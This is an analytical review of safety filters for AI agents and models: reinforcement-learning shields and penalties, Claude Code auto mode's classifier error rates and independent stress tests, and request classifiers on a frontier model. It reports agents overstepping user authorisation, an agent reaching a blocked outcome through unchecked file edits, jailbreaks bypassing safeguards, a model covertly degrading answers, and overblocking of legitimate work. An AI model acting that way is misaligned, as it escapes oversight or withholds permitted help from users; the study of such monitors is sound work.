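Suppose the blocker always stops L in one group of states and never stops it in a second, similar group. With a penalty of 2, L is worth −1.4 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the network can't fully separate the groups, its estimate of L in the second will be a blend of the two values. If the first group's share of the blend is *w*, the estimate is 1 − 2.4*w*, which is below R's value of 0.6 once *w* exceeds one-sixth. With a penalty of 10, a share of 4% is enough. With no penalty, the estimate is 1 − 0.4*w*, which never falls below R's value.

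A coding agent trained with a penalty for blocked actions might be stopped a few times for editing deployment scripts and then start to avoid every configuration file, including ones the blocker would have let it edit. Once the agent stops trying an action, it collects no new evidence that would correct its estimate of that action's value.

Avoidance can also spread to earlier decisions. Some on-policy methods include the results of the agent's random exploratory actions in their estimates. Suppose the agent acts at random on 10% of steps and passes through an area where the blocker stops half of the possible actions, with a penalty of 2 per block. This lowers the expected reward by 0.1 per step, or by 2 over a twenty-step route. The agent may then choose a worse route with fewer blocks, even if it could complete the first route without triggering any. Methods that assume the agent will take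 the best action at every later step don't have this problem.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Besides choosing what to record, the developer chooses how the blocker changes the action. Krasowski and colleagues compare three methods. Masking is the preemptive shielding described earlier, and the other two correct the agent's choice afterwards. Replacement substitutes a safe action, chosen at random or by a backup controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

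Projection, random replacement and masking lead the agent to gather different data. If a robot's speed limit is 10, projection changes every higher proposed speed to 10, so the agent collects a lot of data at the limit and little at lower speeds. Random replacement chooses among all safe speeds with equal probability, which adds exploration. Masking leaves the agent's relative preferences among the allowed actions unchanged, at least when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

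Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady in gusts. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each, and all three methods worked from the same set of safe states. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened much less often. The experiments therefore didn't bear out the advantage projection would seem to have when a block is a mistake, which is that the action carried out is close to the one the agent wanted.

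Projection tended to leave the drone at the edge of the safe region, where few actions were safe on the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with almost no choice. Small numerical errors also sometimes made it impossible to compute a projection.

The result for masking is harder to interpret. When actions are continuous, the researchers' version of masking requires the allowed actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. If the safe actions form a different shape, the box leaves some of them out. Masking may therefore have done worse because it blocked more safe actions, rather than because of how it presented the remaining choices.

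Carelessly implemented masking can also corrupt value estimates. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the best action available there. Suppose the best allowed action is worth 0.6, and a forbidden action that the agent has never tried has an arbitrary estimate of 5. If the algorithm includes the forbidden action, it will value the state at 5 and teach the agent to seek out that state. To avoid this, Krasowski and colleagues consider only the allowed actions when computing the next state's value.

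Of the four kinds of record, the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. Agents trained on it also beat the average of those trained without any blocker. Recording the replacement action, alone or with the penalised proposal, helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

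A penalty therefore helped on average in these tasks, which doesn't contradict the example with L and R. The blocker in these tasks allowed only actions it could verify as safe, so it may have stopped some other safe ones. But it was consistent and based its decisions on positions and speeds that the agent could observe, so the agent could learn where the limit was. The agents trained with a blocker also learned at least as fast as the others, much like those in the 2017 Atari study. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a more carefully chosen penalty and that the method may fail altogether in some.

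### A drone trained with its safety filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested penalties of different sizes. The task was to fly a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, along a figure-eight. A filter predicted the drone's path with a model, allowed for errors in that model, and changed each unsafe command as little as possible. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the drone could not follow the whole path without crossing the limits, and the filter's interventions were often justified.

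The researchers trained some controllers with no filter and others with the filter on. For the second group, they recorded the proposed command and subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. They also started each practice flight from a position that the filter could keep safe. The table shows average scores from tests with the filter on. A perfect score is 250 in simulation and 375 on the real drone.

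| Training | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 263.5 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | – |
| No filter, penalty of 1 for breaking a limit | 199.1 | 311.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 314.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 316.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 305.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | – |

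Training with the filter improved the score by about 7% in simulation and 20% on the real drone, compared with training without a filter or penalty. A controller trained without the filter may keep attempting actions that the filter overrides, which makes the drone jerk back and forth. Part of the gain probably came from the safer starting positions, which also helped when tested separately. The gain over the best controller trained without a filter was only about 2% in simulation and 1% on the real drone.

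The filter also reduced the practice needed. With a weight of 10, the simulated drone reached 80% of its final score seven times faster than the fastest-learning controller trained without a filter. It broke a limit on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% without the filter. Each training step took about five times as long, but that matters less when practice on a real drone is the main expense.

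Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the simulated score from 214.1 to 202.4, almost back to the level of a controller trained with neither filter nor penalty. Flight became smoother, with changes in the rotor commands falling by more than half. The agent had apparently learned to fly more gently but follow the path less closely.

In simulation, this drop was smaller than the roughly 14-point spread between individual test flights, and each setting had only five training runs. The evidence is clearer for the real drone, where raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the score by 10.6 points, while repeated flights varied by only one or two. At a weight of 10, the drone trained with the filter also did worse than the one trained with a penalty for breaking limits instead.

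These results fit the idea that large penalties make an agent avoid useful actions near a limit. But the experiment didn't separate mistaken corrections from necessary ones, so large penalties may cause some of the loss even with a perfect filter.

### A blocker that overestimates risk

A developer can also make a blocker cautious by training it to overestimate danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this for agents that learn about danger only from their own failures. A neural network, called the safety critic, estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises the estimates for actions the agent is currently likely to choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. An action that the agent is likely to choose but has rarely tried is therefore rated as especially risky.

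The critic rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and the agent draws another from its policy. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold depends on the gap between the permitted failure rate and the recent one. Once the recent failure rate reaches the permitted rate, the threshold falls to zero and the critic rejects nearly every action. The agent then has to take the least risky candidate, even though its estimated risk is above the threshold.

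The inflated risk estimates also enter the training objective directly. The agent maximises reward minus a weighted estimate of risk, so it can learn to avoid an action even if the critic never blocks it. The weight changes during training depending on whether the agent stays within the failure limit.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of updates, as it does without the safety limit, but the limit adds a term that slows this down. Part of that term is 1 minus the permitted failure rate, which rises only from 0.97 to 1 when the limit goes from 3% to zero. The term also grows with the weight on estimated risk. A stricter limit would tend to raise that weight, so the weight probably accounts for most of any slowdown.

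The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including driving a car round traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and teaching a four-legged robot to walk. With stricter limits, the agents failed less often, but their reward rose more slowly. At a 3% limit, their reward was still comparable to or better than that of agents trained without a safety limit, and they failed far less often.

Even with the limit at zero, the agents failed quite often early in training, because the critic had not yet learned what was dangerous. Overestimating risk slowed learning without preventing every failure. The paper shows the effect of strictness on reward only as learning curves from four runs per setting, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

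### Strict and lax shields in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) varied both the strictness of a shield and what the agent learned from its blocks. The agent played a version of Snake in which two snakes race to eat their own apples without crashing. At each crossing, the shield calculated the lowest collision risk the agent could still achieve after each possible turn. A strict shield blocked any turn with a risk above 1%, and a lax one blocked only those above 50%.

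One agent trained without a shield and another with the strict shield. Two more agents, one with a strict shield and one with a lax shield, also received a reward of −100 for each turn the shield would block, whether or not they had proposed that turn. Losing a game carried the same penalty.

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, but those with the strict shield did slightly worse than the one with the lax shield. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk of a crash, which gave the opponent time to finish first. Whether those blocks were mistakes depends on how bad a crash is. In a game where a crash is no worse than any other loss, a 1% limit is probably too strict.

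The agent that a lax shield penalized for blocked turns also earned slightly more than the one under a strict shield that sent no penalties. Those two agents differed in both shield and penalties, and the experiment had no agent under a lax shield without penalties. The strict shields allow a cleaner comparison, between agents trained with and without penalties for blocked turns. Both earned rewards for cutting off their opponent, and after training each played 1,000 games with a strict shield on. The agent trained without penalties won 906 games, and the one trained with them won 919. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size, so there is little sign that the penalties helped or hurt.

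In the same test, the agent trained with the lax shield won 925 games and the agent trained with no shield won 913, so the final results were much closer than the training curves suggest. With the shield removed, the three agents trained with one won between 698 and 776 games, while the agent trained without one won 870.

A simpler agent in the same paper benefited much more from training with a shield. With the shield on during play, the version trained with it won 96 games out of 100, and the version trained without it won 54. The agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it couldn't learn why it kept crashing. The penalties for lost games probably distorted what it learned about apples. An accurate blocker prevents this by keeping such failures out of the training data.

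### When a filter doesn't lower final performance

In theory, a blocker need not lower the reward an agent eventually reaches. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this for a perfect filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Such a filter lets every safe action through, like the most permissive shield described earlier, and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The agent learns from the actions it proposes and the rewards that follow, as in the first row of the table of records, and needs no penalty.

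In the proof, any policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so no agent can beat the best safe policy. The filter never changes a safe action, so the best safe policy is still available. An algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will therefore find one as good as the best safe policy in the filtered environment. Oh and colleagues also tested filtered agents on simulated safety tasks. They report no violations during training and final performance at least as good as that of unfiltered agents.

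The theorem covers only the final result, so the agent may still learn more slowly along the way. It also requires the agent to train and run with the same fixed filter. A developer who retrains a classifier halfway through training breaks that condition, because the older records were collected with a blocker that is no longer in use.

Wrong blocks break the other condition, that every safe action gets through. The agent can still learn the best policy that the filter permits, but that policy may be worse than the best safe one. If the filter always blocks L as catastrophic, though it is safe, and carries out R instead, the agent can earn at most 0.6 rather than 1, however long it trains.

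## Blocked actions in coding agents and how users respond

In the experiments so far, the agents had to work under whatever blocker the researchers chose. People who use a coding agent can usually turn its blocker off, and if it interrupts them too often, they may do so and lose its protection. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It blocks actions on real projects, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have published its error rates. Almost all the usage data comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that auto mode works.

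Claude Code originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says that users get tired of clicking "approve" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users could also skip every permission check, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode, now the default, is a compromise in which a classifier decides instead of the user.

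### What auto mode checks

Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read files, search text and navigate code without a check, because these actions change nothing. It can also create and edit files inside the project directory, because the user can review those edits through version control. Users can add rules to always allow other commands. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

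These exemptions prevent some false positives, since the classifier can't wrongly block an action it never checks. But if an exempt action is dangerous, it always gets through.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands and other operations the agent has requested. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. It also leaves out the tools' output, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some useful context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

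Anthropic also tested a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for because it didn't receive their requests. By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier a little more context, such as the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

The default instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to jobs the agent didn't create. They also treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. Under these rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches. Many of the forbidden actions would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, so auto mode blocks more than a tool meant only to prevent catastrophes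 would.

Some wrong blocks come from the default settings rather than the classifier's judgement. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories linked to the project. It blocks pushes to the company's other repositories and writes to a team's cloud storage until someone lists those locations as trusted. A new user may get several wrong blocks that a few lines of configuration would prevent.

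### Two stages of checking

The first stage of the classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published these results from its own tests:

| | False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
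|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The tool calls came from Anthropic's employees. An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

The first stage would stop 850 of 10,000 acceptable calls, and the second would release 810 of those, or about 95% of the wrong flags. The first stage would also stop about 93 of 100 overeager actions, and the second would release about ten of those, or 11% of the correct flags. The second stage is therefore good at separating wrong flags from correct ones, but adding it is somewhat less safe than using the first stage alone.

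The value of the second stage depends on how rare dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't say. If one checked action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million checks include 100 dangerous actions. The second stage then prevents about 81,000 wrong blocks and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. By the cost rule, it is worth having if the average dangerous action is less than about 7,800 times as harmful as a wrong block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the limit drops to about 780. If a wrong block wastes $1 of time, an unwanted change to a test branch probably falls below both limits, but the loss of a $100,000 database is far above them.

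The miss rate is also uncertain. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these examples from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. A stricter standard of consent would catch more of these cases, but it would probably also block more actions that users wanted. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

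### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. Anthropic says the agent usually finds one, so a false positive results in a single retry. In the cost rule, this reduces *g* from the value of the whole session to perhaps a minute of work. But Anthropic doesn't give a success rate, and some actions have no substitute.

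After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, the session ends.

If errors were independent, wrong blocks would rarely trigger these limits. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance that any three acceptable actions in a row would all be blocked is about one in 16 million. Reaching 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 checks on average, or one every five seconds during a seven-hour overnight run. With only the first stage, it would take about 235 checks.

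If a classifier is wrong about what the user allowed, it will probably block every version of the same step. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when auto mode wrongly blocked a command to restart services, the agent retried the restarts one at a time, which led to more wrong blocks. A single error can therefore use up the agent's three attempts and end an unattended session.

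### How often users encounter a block

With a 0.4% false-positive rate and 200 independent checks, a session has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. One customer's data suggests a much lower figure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that a team at the software company Gusto found denials, whether right or wrong, in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026.

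Both figures could be accurate, because many sessions probably have far fewer than 200 checks. File reads and most edits skip the classifier, and one Gusto engineer works in sessions of about twenty minutes. A session with 26 checks has a 10% chance of a wrong block. Wrong blocks also tend to cluster, so more sessions have none. Gusto's work may also differ from that of Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since March.

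Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate work, but the figure can't show this because it counts correct and wrong blocks together. At the March error rates, about half of all blocks would be wrong if one in 200 checked actions were dangerous, and about five in six would be wrong if one in 1,000 were.

### An independent stress test

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on much harder cases. They gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files, and many were vague about the target. One asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system where other jobs had similar names. A fixed rule defined which targets the user had authorised, and a language model judged each action against it. A human checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

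In tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode wrongly blocked 19.8% of safe actions and missed 81.0% of unsafe ones, compared with 0.4% and 17% in Anthropic's tests. They say the results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tests used different kinds of work. Their requests deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas most ordinary tool calls are easy to judge. They also counted only actions that changed something, leaving out harmless reads that would have lowered the false-positive rate.

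File edits explain part of the high miss rate. When an expected command was unavailable, the agent often instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. These files were inside the project directory, so the classifier did not check the edits. The table separates them from the actions the classifier did check.

| Actions | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
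| All | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 27 of 142 (19.0%) |
| File edits, not checked | 0 of 42 | 0 of 51 |
| Checked by the classifier | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 27 of 91 (29.7%) |
| All, low-risk environment | 6 of 65 (9.2%) | 8 of 67 (11.9%) |
| All, high-risk environment | 16 of 46 (34.8%) | 19 of 75 (25.3%) |

The classifier blocked safe and unsafe actions at almost the same rate, so on these requests a block was little evidence that an action was unauthorised. Both error rates were far higher than Anthropic's figures. A different threshold can't explain that gap, so the classifier was much worse at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones.

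The classifier also blocked more actions in high-risk environments, such as live production systems. Under the cost rule, a blocker should be more cautious where harm would be greater, but here the extra caution affected safe actions more than unsafe ones.

Some of the 22 false positives may come from the test and auto mode using different standards for what users had authorised. In some requests, the user said only that a stale job "could use attention". The test's rule counted cancelling that job as authorised, but under auto mode's instructions, the classifier should not read much permission into a vague remark.

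With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when it skipped all permission checks. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to blocks on unauthorised service restarts, but their data contains only one correct block in that group. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, with one run per task, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Judging a command by its effects

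Some wrong blocks are unavoidable if a classifier can read a command but can't tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it deletes only files the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the source code.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin was always a false positive.

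Auto mode blocked the necessary command in four of the 102 twins (3.9%). This is about ten times Anthropic's false-positive rate, but four blocks are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also replaced the model behind the classifier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Auto mode did little to prevent harm in these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones still ended badly.

Wu and colleagues then varied the information available to an approver of their own, a language model that allows or blocks each command:

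| Information available | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Giving the approver the full dialogue made it more likely to treat both dangerous tasks and their safe twins as suspicious. Having the model predict a command's effects prevented more harm, but the approver still blocked as many safe twins because the actual effects remained uncertain. The approver could reliably distinguish the two groups only when it was given the observed effects.

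The system runs the command in an isolated container and records what changes. If the approver allows the command, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason for the block. These steps add about half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one, on top of the few seconds the approver takes.

In these tasks, the harm was always damage to a file that nobody had asked to change, which is easy to recognise afterwards. The researchers also ran 682 more varied tasks in Claude Code, with the same agent and the same model making the decisions. Replacing auto mode's classifier with their method reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%. The share of tasks completed safely rose only slightly, from 44.0% to 45.5%. The method also can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as a message to another person, so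 the system has to cut off network access during the trial run.

### How people respond to frequent prompts

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one proposed action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they seem to give plans more thought.

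There is better evidence that many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which lets the agent run almost anything.

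Some of these choices are sensible. A single click on "don't ask again" is enough to count towards the 62%, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode for isolated machines, where the agent can do little damage. The figures don't show how many people use bypass mode where it is dangerous.

A stricter blocker can provide less protection overall if users bypass it. In the March tests, the first stage alone caught 93.4% of overeager actions, and both stages together caught 83%. Suppose the extra wrong blocks from using only the first stage led people to turn the blocker off for 11% of their work. If that work were as dangerous as the rest, the first stage would catch 0.89 × 93.4%, or about 83%, of all overeager actions, the same as both stages together. If people turned it off for more than 11% of their work, using the first stage alone would be less safe, even before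 counting the time lost to false positives.

Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about prescriptions. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two university hospitals where doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts about drug allergies and interactions, or 93%. In another study, at two large medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue from one kind of alert may also make doctors less responsive to other kinds, according to the review.

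A high override rate could mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that most warnings are useless. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate, in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* lists clinical irrelevance among the usual reasons for overriding an alert. Ignoring an irrelevant alert does no harm in itself, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors overlook important alerts too.

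These studies support Axelsson's worry that people stop trusting an alarm that is usually false. They apply most directly to permission prompts, which a user can dismiss with a click. In auto mode, a tired user would have to switch modes to get the same effect.

### The tester study

Anthropic also directly compared auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

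The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with frequent prompts making people less attentive over time, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

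The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers because their own code and data were not at risk. Someone working on a live customer database might well read each prompt more closely. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to judge than the ambiguous requests in the stress test.

The results also include no false-positive rate for auto mode. A blocker that stopped everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so catching 89% of them doesn't show that auto mode is useful unless there is also evidence that it lets most safe actions through. Anthropic's reported false-positive rate of 0.4% suggests that it does, but that figure comes from a different sample and an earlier version of the classifier.

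Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. One of the Gusto engineers Vorwerck interviewed does this when he changes production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes. The rate of serious harm may therefore be higher in manual sessions because more is at stake.

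Other customers have kept auto mode but adjusted it. An engineering manager at Garner Health set it not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want the agent to contact people on his behalf. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to the classifier. These users are in effect setting different thresholds for different actions, in line with the cost rule. Vorwerck's examples are all satisfied customers, though, so they don't show how common such adjustments are.

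Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests than other users. This correlation doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Developers who delegate a lot of work to agents have the most to gain from auto mode, and they might have shipped more code anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the changes were. To find out how much permission prompts reduce output, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar developers to work with or without auto mode and compare the finished work.

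## Blocked requests in frontier models

A request classifier screens users' requests and the model's answers, whereas auto mode screens the actions an agent is about to take. With a request classifier, the danger usually comes from the user, who might want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The classifier can't check what the user will do with the answer, and people who want to get past it can reword a refused request until something works.

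Request classifiers also run on the most capable models. The trade-off is the same, because serious misuse is rare but could do enormous harm. Independent testers have measured how a model's scores change when the classifiers intervene. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

### The safety margin

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch post that people could use Fable 5's skills in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Separate classifiers therefore screen requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch)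 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes which cybersecurity requests the model's classifiers block. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous requests that could serve attack or defence, such as one to find security vulnerabilities. They also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

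The margin partly makes up for a classifier's ordinary errors, but it also protects against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier's boundary lies well outside the dangerous area, such a jailbreak gives the attacker only harmless answers.

This protection can block many more acceptable requests. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, catching 99% of harmful requests meant stopping 25% of acceptable ones. If attackers can reword their requests so that the scores fall by one standard deviation, the developer has to lower the cut-off by the same amount to keep catching 99% of them. The classifier then stops 63% of acceptable requests.

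A wide margin also let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company blocked almost all biology requests at launch, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. That delay would also have affected people who wanted help with unrelated work, such as accounting software.

Fallback makes false positives less harmful, because it reduces *g* in the cost rule to the difference between the two models' answers. That difference may be zero for an easy question. But according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another block, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model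 reads, so a user can lose access to Fable 5 partway through a task because of text someone else wrote.

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Individual users' rates could also be far from the average. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and security engineers who always triggered the safeguards, and only 1% of the other sessions triggered them, the average would be just under 5%.

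### Complaints, suspension and return

Some of the angriest complaints were about a limit that users couldn't detect. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's system card, a long technical document, disclosed an extra safeguard. Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The researchers who objected included some who usually side with the company.

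Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. In an announcement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time.

A hidden block does more damage than a visible one. The user may rely on an answer without knowing it is deliberately poor. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, so the developer loses one of its few sources of evidence about wrong blocks. But Anthropic warned that the new safeguards might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

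The visible blocks annoyed people too. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the classifier flags harmless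 requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

The direct reduction in harm may not justify these extra blocks. Anthropic found that several weaker models already available to the public could do everything the Amazon report described. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a miss adds little harm, so *H* is small. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but even if its account is right, the stricter classifier may still have been justified. Fable 5 had been unavailable for nearly three weeks, and another suspension would have hurt users far more than some extra fallbacks.

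### What blocking did to test scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the newsletter The Batch while Fable 5 was suspended, collects results from independent testers. The scores depended heavily on how testers counted blocked questions. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered the questions that Fable 5 was blocked from answering. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, Fable 5 refused those questions unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

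The first three comparisons in the table come from the newsletter, and the fourth comes from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model in September.

| Test | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a mix of economically useful tasks | 75.14% with refused questions retried on Opus 4.8 | 74.92% with refusals counted as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% with refused questions retried on Opus 4.8 | 55.56% with refusals counted as failures |
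| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did itself | 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding tasks for agents | 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 | 55.8% for Fable 5.1 |

Both GPQA Diamond scores belong to the blocked model, and they differ only because the company Vals AI changed how it counted refusals. The 37.6-point drop is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It answered 56% correctly itself, so it refused no more than 44%.

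A company that used the API without fallback would have received no answer to about four in ten of these questions. Users of Anthropic's own apps would have been affected much less. With fallback on, blocking can have lowered Fable 5's score by at most 6.8 points, because no model can score above 100%.

These were exam questions, so hardly any of the refusals can have prevented harm. Anthropic had set the classifier to catch most biology and chemistry, so the refusals weren't errors in the usual sense. Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers had a similar but smaller problem with GPQA's chemistry questions. On the broader Vals Index, refusals lowered the score by only 0.22 points, because few of its questions covered the blocked subjects.

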